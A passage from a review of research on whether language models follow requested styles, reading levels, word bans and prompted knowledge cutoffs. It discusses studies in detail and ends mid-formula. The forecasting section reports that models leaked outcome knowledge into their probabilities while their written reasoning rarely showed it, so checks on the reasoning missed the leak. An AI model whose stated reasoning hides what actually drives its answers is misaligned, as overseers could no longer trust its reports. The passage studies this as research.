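Current models usually adopt a clearly described style when a prompt asks for it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 20 prompts with and without a requested style or format. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B. All six complied on at least 18 of the 20 prompts when the request was included, and none produced the style or format on more than five when it was left out.

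The same six models served as judges, and a majority of the other five decided each case. Because the test included the control prompts, it shows that the instruction had a large effect. But the test was small, and for a model that complied on 18 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%. Jalal-Kamali used these prompts only to check that the models responded to instructions before testing them on harder ones, and so presumably did not mean these to be difficult.

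### Humour

Later research on humour mostly asks which of two jokes is better. In *HumorRank* (2026), two language models judged jokes from nine models in pairs, and a tournament matched up models with similar records. The Bradley–Terry model then turned wins and losses into a strength θ for each model, on the assumption that

P(joke from i beats joke from j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Adding the same number to every θ leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no zero point. The best of nine models could write very funny jokes, or dull jokes that are still better than the other models' jokes. This kind of ranking therefore can't be converted into a compliance rate for "make it funny".

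The two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, produced nearly the same ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.889. With nine models and no ties, this means they disagreed on the order of only two of the 36 pairs. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but two similar models may share biases that people don't have. *HumorRank* also reports that, when both jokes were funny, the judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Rank had more to do with comic technique, such as incongruity and brevity, than with model size, and small models with special training did about as well as much larger ones.

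People often disagree about which joke is better. *HumorGen* (2026) used three raters, who had passed a qualification task, to compare 60 pairs of jokes. All three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs; chance would produce 25% if each rater had to pick one of the two jokes. Krippendorff's alpha for the raters and a model judge together was 0.412. That is too high for a choice between two jokes with so few unanimous verdicts, so the raters may also have been allowed to call a tie. Either way, a ranking based on such verdicts needs many pairs to be reliable.

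*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tests models on Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give witty replies to a prompt. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 replied to 200 topics, half of them images, and people rated the replies for overall funniness and five other qualities. GPT-4.1 also wrote a deliberately serious reply to each topic, as a baseline for testing whether models are funny at all. If its humorous replies scored no higher than its serious ones, the request for humour would have achieved nothing, even if the humorous replies scored higher than another model's.

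*HumorGen* also describes a failure that resembles the one Lu and colleagues found. In its examples, models that reason before answering often found a good comic angle in their reasoning, then explained it at such length in the joke that the punchline suffered. In both cases the text explains what is supposed to be funny, although these models do attempt a joke, whereas text-davinci-002 often only wrote about humour.

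### Imitating an author

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, evaluated author imitation with a measure of distance instead of raters. They selected 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent. A model read three reviews by one person and had to write a review in the same style about a different kind of product. Each of six models wrote 400 reviews, half from a simple prompt and half from a longer one with advice on style and a strict ban on copying.

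Gupta and Ishihara compared the texts by measuring the cosine distance between their embeddings, using an embedding model trained to recognise authors. The distance is small when two texts are similar in style. Pairs of real reviews by the same person had an average distance of 0.197, and pairs by different people 0.371. A pair by one author was closer than a pair by two authors about 96% of the time. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the reviews in the prompt was below 0.265, the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of pair.

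| Model | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

On average, most of the models wrote less like the target author than another randomly chosen reviewer would. They kept to a recognisable style of their own. Inconsistency in the authors' own writing can't explain the low scores, because any two reviews by the same author would have passed.

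Gemini 3 Pro's lead came largely from copying. With the simple prompt, 743 sentences in its reviews exactly matched sentences in the originals. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 such matches in total when they compared three reviews by each author with three others by the same author. The amount of text differs somewhat between the two comparisons, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Gemini also reused one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", with "fitbit" replaced by "the developers". With the longer prompt, which banned copying, exact matches fell only to 690, while the success rate rose from 29% to 36%. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the longer prompt improved the imitation.

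The 32.5% is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the measure than of skill at imitation. The same weakness affects any automatic similarity measure when the prompt contains samples of the target text. Checking for shared sentences is a simple safeguard.

Famous authors are a different case, because much of their work may be in a model's training data. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares excerpts from models given only instructions and examples in the prompt with excerpts from GPT-4o models fine-tuned on one author's books. The correlation between experts' ratings of writing quality and of faithfulness to the author's style was 0.64 for prompting and 0.39 for fine-tuning. For general readers, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.45. The paper takes the 0.64 correlation as a sign that prompting alone does not capture an author's style and that recognizable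 signs of AI writing lowered both ratings.

That reading is plausible, but a correlation doesn't show how good the imitations were, because ratings can rise and fall together whether or not most of the texts are faithful. Direct comparisons are more informative. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges saw a passage by the original author and two imitations, one by a human writer and one by a model, and decided which imitation was closer in style. Three expert and five lay judges made each comparison. The majority decided the result, and each judge had to justify their choice with details from the text.

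### Drifting back to the default style

When a prompt doesn't ask for a style, models write in a default one. In Kim and Jurgens's plot, the models' default answers lay close to those written under the instruction to use only professional language, while people's answers lay close to those with "short, punchy words". Over a long conversation, models may slip from a requested style into this default.

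In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether models return to their default style during long conversations. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each went through 100 conversations of 100 turns, on entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. Each model did this once with no special instruction, once with an instruction to be sarcastic, and once with an instruction to be cold and impersonal. A language model scored all 90,000 replies for qualities such as empathy and negative emotion. The user's messages were fixed in advance and identical in all three versions, so any difference in style comes from the instruction or from chance. However, this also means the user never reacts to a rude reply, as a real person might. Reani and colleagues regard a return to the default as a sign that the developer, not the user, controls the model's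 manner, particularly when a user has good reason to want a cold tone.

*Style Amnesia* (2025) gives a clear example of such a loss in speech. Users asked for an angry voice and, one turn later, for a sad one. GPT-4o spoke sadly in 82% of its replies right after the change but in only 40% two turns later, while Gemini Live stayed fairly stable. A tone of voice may be harder to keep up than a written style, so the numbers don't carry over directly to text.

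Models can also drift away from their default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) matched that of the usual assistant persona. The match weakened in conversations about therapy and the philosophy of AI. Those users hadn't asked for a fixed style, and the study measured internal activity rather than the text. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every long conversation pulls a model back towards polite professional prose. A tester should compare late replies both with early ones and with replies at the same point in a conversation without the style instruction.

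### Reading level

Reading level looks easier to check, because formulas can estimate it. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 9.9. Cutting every sentence in half lowers the grade to 6.0, even if the words are no easier. A model can therefore reach the requested grade without making the text easy to understand, or by leaving out the difficult content. *RephQA* (2025), a benchmark of public health questions, checks both the grade of an answer and whether its information is still accurate.

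Older models followed the requested reading grade only loosely. According to *MedReadCtrl* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 deviated further from the requested grade as it rose from 1 to 12, while a Llama 3 model trained for this task stayed close to it. The paper introduces that trained model, so an independent comparison would be useful. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* summarises several other studies, in which models moved a text towards the requested level but often missed it or changed the meaning.

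Part of the problem may be that the name of a level gives a model little information about what to write. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) tests whether models need more than the name by comparing five prompts for Arabic essays. The levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which describes language ability from A1 for beginners to C2. One prompt states no level and serves as a control. Another only names the level, and the other three add rules on sentence structure, a list of suitable words, or both.

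### Spanish for absolute beginners

Even a text at the lowest level can contain too many unknown words for absolute beginners. Getino-Diez and García-Madariaga (2026), in *Linguistic Control in AI Text Generation*, wanted Spanish texts that used only what a class had learned by week 11. They attached a vocabulary list and a set of example sentences that covered every permitted grammatical structure. In late 2024, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 720 city descriptions, personal introductions and dialogues under these limits.

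A program found words that were not on the list. One person marked the forbidden structures by hand, and a second checked the markings. Half the texts came from a standard prompt and half from an extended one, which repeated the rules and stressed that the readers were beginners.

| Model and prompt | Words not on the list | Forbidden structures per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, standard | 10.32% | 1.43 |
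| ChatGPT-4o, extended | 4.39% | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 0.93% | 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extended | 0.46% | 0 |

Readers need to know roughly 95% to 98% of the words in a text to understand it, according to research that Getino-Diez and García-Madariaga cite. By that standard, Claude's texts were suitable with either prompt, while ChatGPT's were barely suitable, and only with the extended one. Claude's texts averaged about 230 words, so even a rate of 0.46% means about one forbidden word per text. If these words were spread at random, only about a third of the texts would contain none, so Claude would have broken a strict reading of the constraint in most texts, even though nearly all its words were allowed.

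Compliance also varied with the type of text. Dialogues had the smallest share of words that were not on the list (2.44%, averaged over both models and prompts) and personal introductions the largest (5.25%). City descriptions had the fewest forbidden structures. A teacher who tested only dialogues would have underestimated the share of unlisted words in the other texts.

Vocabulary and grammar limits can also damage the meaning. With the extended prompt, Claude used no forbidden structures, but in six introductions it wrote a sentence like "I speak French because I live in Paris for three years". The natural sentence needs a past tense, which the class had not yet learned. Claude could have given a different reason, but it kept this one and used the wrong tense. A checker for forbidden structures would pass these sentences, and a beginner might learn the mistake.

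### When raters disagree about the style

Nobody can settle what counts as humorous or as science fiction the way a teacher can settle which words are on a list. Lu and colleagues give, as an example of failed science fiction, a story in which cats rule a future world and humans are their servants. The paid raters apparently disagreed, since the stories from that prompt averaged 1.5, one of the higher scores for any genre. Many readers would probably side with the raters. The answer depends on whether a future setting is enough to make a story science fiction or whether it must also contain science.

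Some disagreements between raters disappear once the tester chooses a definition. If science fiction has to include an invented technology, raters can look for one. A stricter definition helps less with humour, because two people can agree on what the word means and still laugh at different things. The constraint should then name an audience, as in "funny to most ten-year-olds", and the raters should come from that audience. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a humour-writing contest, takes this approach by modelling an audience's preferences.

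Even with the right audience, the compliance rate depends on how the tester combines the ratings. Suppose a share r of readers would call a text funny. If three random readers vote and the majority decides, the text passes with probability

3r² − 2r³.

Under majority vote, a text that 60% of readers find funny passes 65% of the time with three raters and 73% with nine. A larger panel would therefore raise the compliance rate for a set of such texts, even with the same texts and audience.

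The average share of raters who approve doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is 60% for a panel of any size. But 60% could mean that six texts in ten amuse everyone or that every text amuses six readers in ten. In the first case, the model sometimes fails to be funny. In the second, its jokes may be as good as anyone's, which researchers can check by having the same readers rate jokes written by people.

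## Words, subjects and knowledge the model is told to leave out

A ban on a word is among the easiest constraints to check, and readers rarely disagree about whether a text follows it. Measured compliance ranges from 56% to 98%, depending largely on how hard the text is to write without the word. Bans on knowledge, such as "answer as if it were 2018", are harder to follow and to check, because a fact can shape an answer without appearing in it.

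### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana banned the word that best answers each prompt. A typical prompt asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete "The capital of France is ___" in one word, without using "Paris". The 2,500 prompts are split equally among five groups: idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, common sense, short creative contexts and surreal sentences. To make sure each prompt had an obvious answer, Rana kept it only if another language model, which had not seen the intended word, gave that word as its answer.

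Rana measures the pull towards the forbidden word by its semantic pressure, P₀. This is the probability that the model's answer begins with the word when nothing forbids it:

P₀ = Σ_v P(v) · P(word ends | v)

The sum runs over the word's spellings, such as "paris", "Paris" and "PARIS". P(v) is the probability that the model writes spelling v. The other factor is the probability that the next token doesn't continue the word, so "Parisian" doesn't count. P₀ is the rate at which the model would write the word given the control prompt, which leaves out the ban.

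With the ban in place, the 40,000 answers broke it at these rates:

| Semantic pressure P₀ | Prompts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

For P₀ = 0.1, the exponent is 2.674 and e^2.674 is about 14.5, so the predicted violation rate is 1/15.5, or about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.466 and the rate is 1/2.59, or 39%.

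The ban fails far more often in the second case, but it also has a much larger effect. Without it, the word would have appeared 90% of the time, so the ban prevents more than half of the violations. In the first case, it only lowers the rate from 10% to 6%. The fitted curve never falls below 5%, even for a word the model would otherwise never have used. Such a curve can be wrong at its ends, but the data for low-pressure prompts also suggest that a ban can make a word more likely. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in 942 of these prompts and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the other 62, so the overall average barely changed.

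Pressure predicts group averages much better than results for single prompts. The curve accounts for 93% of the variation between the averages of the five groups in the table, but it fits single answers poorly (a pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 1 would be perfect). Two prompts with the same pressure can have very different violation rates.

These prompts also make the ban conflict with answering correctly. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model may write only one word, it can obey a ban on "Paris" only by giving a wrong or evasive answer. The 44% violation rate at high pressure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models use a banned word in an essay, where they have room to phrase things differently.

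### Where the suppression fails inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes each token in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. To see where the ban takes effect, Rana used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its internal activity after an earlier layer. This gives a rough estimate of which word the model would choose if processing stopped there.

Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability with or without the ban. It emerged in layers 22 to 27. Rana then compared prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the ban with prompts where it complied, at similar levels of pressure. For pressures of 0.8 and above, the final probabilities of the word's first token were:

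| Outcome with the ban | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Model complied | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model used the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Without the ban in the prompt, the two groups look the same. With it, the banned word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model complies, but keeps rising when it doesn't. Part of this gap is expected because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word was the model's top prediction, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing where the paths separate.

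Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network, which transforms what attention has gathered. Both contribute to the difference between complying and failing. In layer 27, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score more when the model failed (by 12.4) than when it complied (by 9.7), and attention lowered the score less when the model failed (by 0.8) than when it complied (by 1.2).

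These results are correlations, so Rana also intervened in the model. On 250 prompts with the ban, Rana replaced the model's activity at the point of answering with its activity on the same prompt without the ban, one layer at a time. Replacing it in layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. On prompts where the model had complied, replacing it after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38.

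The last figure is expected, because replacing the final layer's output restores the answer the model gives without the ban. The result for layer 25 is more useful. Replacing the activity there raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers could retrieve the instruction again from the other tokens and restore most of the suppression. This is good evidence that a successful ban takes effect very late in this model. The experiment doesn't show why the same layers suppress one word but not another.

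### Does naming a word make it more likely?

An instruction such as "do not say Paris" can make a language model more likely to say the word, much as people who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of one. Rana found that the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, where the model said the word anyway, and in 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out. In the remaining third, it made little difference.

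The effect was typical only at low pressure, where failures are rare. Across all the prompts where naming the word made it more likely, the model still complied with about 59%. Rana suggests naming a category instead, as in "do not mention any cities", but did not test this. The advice is plausible for words that the model would probably not use anyway. It offers less help when the prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris", because the question itself makes the word likely.

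Attending more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" does not explain the model's failures, because the model did this in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The earlier version of the study lacked this comparison and several other corrections, so citations should use the numbers from version 2.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a much more general rebound. They gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The filler was related text, grammatical but nearly empty text, or repetition. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token. Their measure of rebound is

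Δ = log₂ p(word after this filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers)

One unit of Δ means the probability has doubled. Mann and colleagues treat the longest fillers as a baseline because the instruction should no longer have an effect by then. They conclude that the ban made the word more likely, because Δ was positive soon after the instruction for most models.

But a language model tends to repeat words that have just appeared, whether or not the prompt bans them. "Sheep" could be more probable right after "Do not mention sheep" because the word is recent. The effect faded quickly, as this explanation would predict. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler type, it had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the filler lengths. Mann and colleagues included a condition without the instruction, but it also left out the banned word. To separate the effect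 of naming a word from the effect of banning it, the test would need a control that mentions sheep without banning them, such as "Some farms also keep sheep".

Most of the nine models were also old or small, and several, such as GPT-2 and OPT, had no instruction tuning, so there is no reason to expect them to obey a ban. gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest, was the clearest exception to the rebound, showing little or none. The study measured probabilities rather than finished texts, so it gives no compliance rate for any model.

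Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. About 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads, most of them in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Rana found the decisive changes near the end of Qwen's 28 layers. The models, tasks and methods differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they are a reason not to expect this failure to arise in the same place in every model.

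### Three ways to forbid a word in Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using several closely related words, and the others try to guess it. As in Rana's test, the forbidden words are the natural ones to use. But the player has a whole description in which to work around them, and the guesses show whether the description still works. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models describe the target words on 194 Italian cards in at most 30 words each. They forbade the other words on each card in three ways.

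The simplest method was to list the forbidden words in the prompt and ban them along with any word from the same root. Two other methods blocked tokens while the model was writing, which is a form of constrained decoding. One blocked a fixed list of tokens that overlapped with the forbidden stems. The other let the model finish each word, checked it, and went back to try again if the word broke the ban.

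For the last method, the researchers left the forbidden words out of the prompt and changed the model's internal activity instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, then pushed the activity away from those features at every step.

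| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban (control) | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocked tokens, fixed list | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocked tokens, word by word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Changed internal activity | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

In the control row, where the models were not instructed to avoid it, they used a forbidden word or otherwise broke the game's rules on two thirds or more of the cards. A plain instruction removed most of these violations. Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b a lot, presumably because the model could try out a description and check it for forbidden words before answering.

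For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, blocking tokens appears to do worse than the prompt, even though it makes the forbidden words nearly impossible to produce. This is because the scores also count a description as a failure if it contains the word to be guessed. The prompt never banned that word, and Candussio and colleagues wanted to see how often the models would use it anyway. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used it in 3.1% of its descriptions with the prompt and in 17.5% with either kind of blocking. When the system blocked the related words, the model often used the answer instead, and almost every failure with blocked tokens was of this kind.

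Blocking can also remove harmless words. The card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, bans the phrase *per la miseria*. The fixed list therefore blocked *per* and *la*, two of the most common words in Italian, and every token that overlapped with them, 2,171 in all. Checking complete words avoids many of these accidental bans but requires more computation.

The method that changed the model's internal activity was the weakest at enforcing the ban, and even its 55.7% may overstate its success. In the sample that people read, 45% of its descriptions switched to another language. An English description can easily pass a check for Italian words, so part of the gain over the control may come from the change of language.

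People found it hard to guess the word from any of the models' descriptions. They guessed it from 38% of the descriptions written with blocked tokens, 31% of those written with changed activity and 23% of those written with the ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking leads to more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes the model overly cautious. The evidence for this is thin because chance could explain the differences. The percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. Some descriptions may also have been easy only because they contained the answer.

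By comparison, people guessed the word from 85% of other people's careful written descriptions and 95% of their spontaneous ones. People also broke the rules. By the strict standard, which also bans related forms, 97.5% of the careful descriptions complied, but only 82.1% of the spontaneous ones did. Gemma's 91.2% with a plain prompt falls between these two rates, although its descriptions were much less helpful.

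### Words the text can do without

These failures are compatible with a 2026 test of 15 models in which 98% of outputs complied with a ban on a single word. The tests used different models and differed in how much the model needed the banned word. Rana banned the answer itself from a one-word reply. The Taboo cards ban the most useful words but leave 30 words for a paraphrase. In most ordinary writing, many other words would work as well as the banned one, and the text might well have left it out anyway.

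Neither 56% nor 98% is therefore the general rate at which language models obey negative constraints. A tester can predict which result is closer by running the control prompt. If the word appears in most of the control texts, the tester should also check how the compliant texts avoid it, because a model can satisfy the ban by leaving out something the reader needs.

Punctuation falls between these extremes. In November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now obeyed instructions to avoid em dashes, which many readers had come to see as a sign of machine writing. A writer can always replace an em dash with a comma, a colon or a full stop without changing the meaning. But a model that tends to use em dashes has many opportunities to do so in a long answer, so a small chance of a slip each time can add up to a large chance over the whole answer.

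OpenAI's statement is a product claim, not a compliance rate. Users who want to check it for their own purposes need texts long enough that the control version contains several em dashes, and they have to decide what counts as compliance. Replacing every em dash with a spaced hyphen follows the literal instruction but does little for a user who was tired of the sentence rhythm.

A ban on a subject is harder to check than a ban on a word or a character. "The city on the Seine" refers to Paris without naming it, and a list of forbidden words can't catch every such phrase. One way to check is to show readers the text without the instruction and ask them to guess which subject the writer had to avoid. If they can often name it, but can't do so from texts written for the same request without the ban, the subject is probably still there in some form.

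### Writing as if the date were earlier

A prompted knowledge cutoff is an instruction to answer as if the model's training data ended on a given date. If it worked, researchers could use past events to test how well models forecast. Otherwise, a model trained on reports of the 2024 election can't be fairly tested on predicting the result, and waiting for new events takes months or years.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two such instructions. One tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a certain year and that it must assume it has never learned anything later. They tested them on three kinds of question:

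- 675 questions about facts that changed, such as whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, with a cutoff of 1970.
- 303 words that are new or have gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010.
- 689 questions about the consequences of a later event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff of 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody yet knows about the pandemic that delayed them.

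DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the changed facts, 70.0% of the word meanings and only 19.2% of the consequences. The models usually withheld a fact when asked for it directly, but when the fact only influenced the right answer, their answers mostly still relied on it.

The 70.0% success rate for word meanings comes from a lenient measure. Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction moved the model's definition any closer to the old meaning, as measured by the similarity of sentence embeddings. An instruction that only changed the wording at random would succeed about half the time. A definition could also count as a success while still describing the video app.

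Models that reason before answering did far better on questions about consequences. With the first of the two instructions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. This may be because reasoning lets a model work out what someone in 2018 would have expected. Reasoning made no consistent difference on the other two kinds of question.

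*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused these questions but kept only those about facts and consequences that all the tested models answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o's success rate on consequences was 56.7%, about four times as high as in the earlier study. Selecting questions this way may explain much of the increase. A model that never learned that the Olympics took place in 2021 answers 2020 with or without the cutoff, and a measure that requires a changed answer counts this as a failure. The earlier study's low success rates may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as failures to set knowledge aside.

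A changed answer can also be wrong. Asai and colleagues added a stricter measure, which requires the answer that would be correct at the cutoff. They used it to compare several additions to the basic instruction:

| Instruction, questions about consequences | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Plus "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
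| Plus restating the cutoff first | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Plus restating it, then recalling dated facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Briefly stating the cutoff before answering helped all three models, while free step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning about the question brings up facts from after the cutoff. This is compatible with the good results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length. The step-by-step prompt also made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model.

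Asai and colleagues also tested how the time between the cutoff and the event affects success. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The basic instruction succeeded 67.3% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 74.9% when it was nine years earlier. Restating the cutoff and recalling dated facts raised the average over all distances from 72.0% to 89.5%.

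But the correct answer in all of these cases is "no". A model that answered "no" whenever a question contained the word "cutoff" would score 100%, even if it could not tell what people knew at a given date. To rule this out, a test would also need cutoffs after the event, where the correct answer is "yes". Any test of withheld knowledge should likewise include some questions about things the model is still allowed to know.

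### Hiding a fact and removing its influence

In forecasting, a model told to ignore what it knows has to give the same probabilities as a model that really doesn't know the outcome, not just change its answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the training data of all nine models ended, and the rest afterwards. The researchers told the models to answer both groups using only information from before January 2023.

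Their measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

Li, Wang and colleagues give two good reasons to reject the explanation that the later questions were simply harder. First, human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243). Second, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that resolved after both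 models' training data ended.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn heavily reported events, such as elections, more strongly. The pattern resembles Rana's finding that a ban fails most often when the model's tendency to give the banned answer is strongest, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

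The models' forecasts still benefited from knowledge of the outcome, even though their written reasoning rarely showed it. When the prompt asked for written reasoning, an automatic check found no later information in it in more than 98% of cases, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Reasoning models' texts contained later information slightly less often than those of other models, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067.

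In one example, the question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%. It then gave a probability of 4%, close to the true outcome of no ceasefire. Nothing in the quoted reasoning breaks the rule. The model may have used its knowledge of the outcome, or it may have had ordinary reasons to go lower, and only the pattern of answers over many questions can show which.

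In another case, the leak was visible. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the accession and gave a probability of 100%. A checker that looks for dates and events after the cutoff could catch this answer but would miss the ceasefire forecast.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better at cutoffs, but the tasks differ. To say that the Olympics should take place in 2020, a model only has to work out which answer fits the earlier date, and it can use its knowledge of the pandemic to do so. An honest forecast requires that knowledge of the outcome have no effect on the number it gives, and the model has no earlier state to return to.

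A prompted cutoff can thus be good enough for a story set in 1995 or a museum guide who has never heard of smartphones, because instructions are best at preventing open mistakes, which readers will notice. It is not good enough for testing forecasting fairly on past events. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend using only questions that resolved after the training data of every model in the test ends.

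### Simulated pupils and novices

Telling a model to write as if it were less able raises the same difficulty. Teachers in training could practise on simulated pupils, and test developers could use them to estimate how hard a question is before real pupils see it. Both uses require the simulated pupil to make believable mistakes.

A short instruction to answer as a weak student barely changes how well models do on exams. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models answer questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each model answered them normally and then as a weak, an average and a strong student. When models answered as a weak student, their accuracy typically differed from their normal accuracy by less than a percentage point.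 GPT-5's accuracy went from 92.4% to 91.4% in SAT mathematics and from 97.6% to 97.8% in SAT reading.

Li, Chen and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge and argue that the models are too capable to fail on request. The result shows that "answer as a weak student" isn't enough. But they deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would interpret the term. They also gave no examples of real mistakes and didn't specify how many answers should be wrong, or which ones.

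More specific instructions seem to work better. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-4's bugs with real students' bugs. GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of errors without guidance, but realistic patterns when the prompt described the common errors and how often each occurs. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites a 2024 study in which simulating different ability levels depended on a well-written prompt.

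Unlike "be a weak student", the instruction "make these errors this often" is close to an ordinary positive constraint, because it tells the model what to write. The model doesn't have to lose any knowledge, only to choose a particular wrong answer. But someone has to know the errors in advance, and a simulation that only repeats them can't predict how students will do on a new kind of question. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general objection that a model can't "unknow" a method once it has learned it, so expert habits still shape what it writes as a novice.

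These habits show when a teacher responds to the model's answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models playing a pupil who has just given a wrong answer. Suppose the pupil works out 182 − 125 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column and gets 63 instead of 57. Useful feedback would explain borrowing. The study compared such targeted feedback with feedback about a different, plausible mistake and with a bare statement that the answer is wrong.

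If the simulated pupil really holds the misconception, only the targeted feedback should reliably lead to the correct answer. Do and colleagues measure this with the Selective Flip Score:

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

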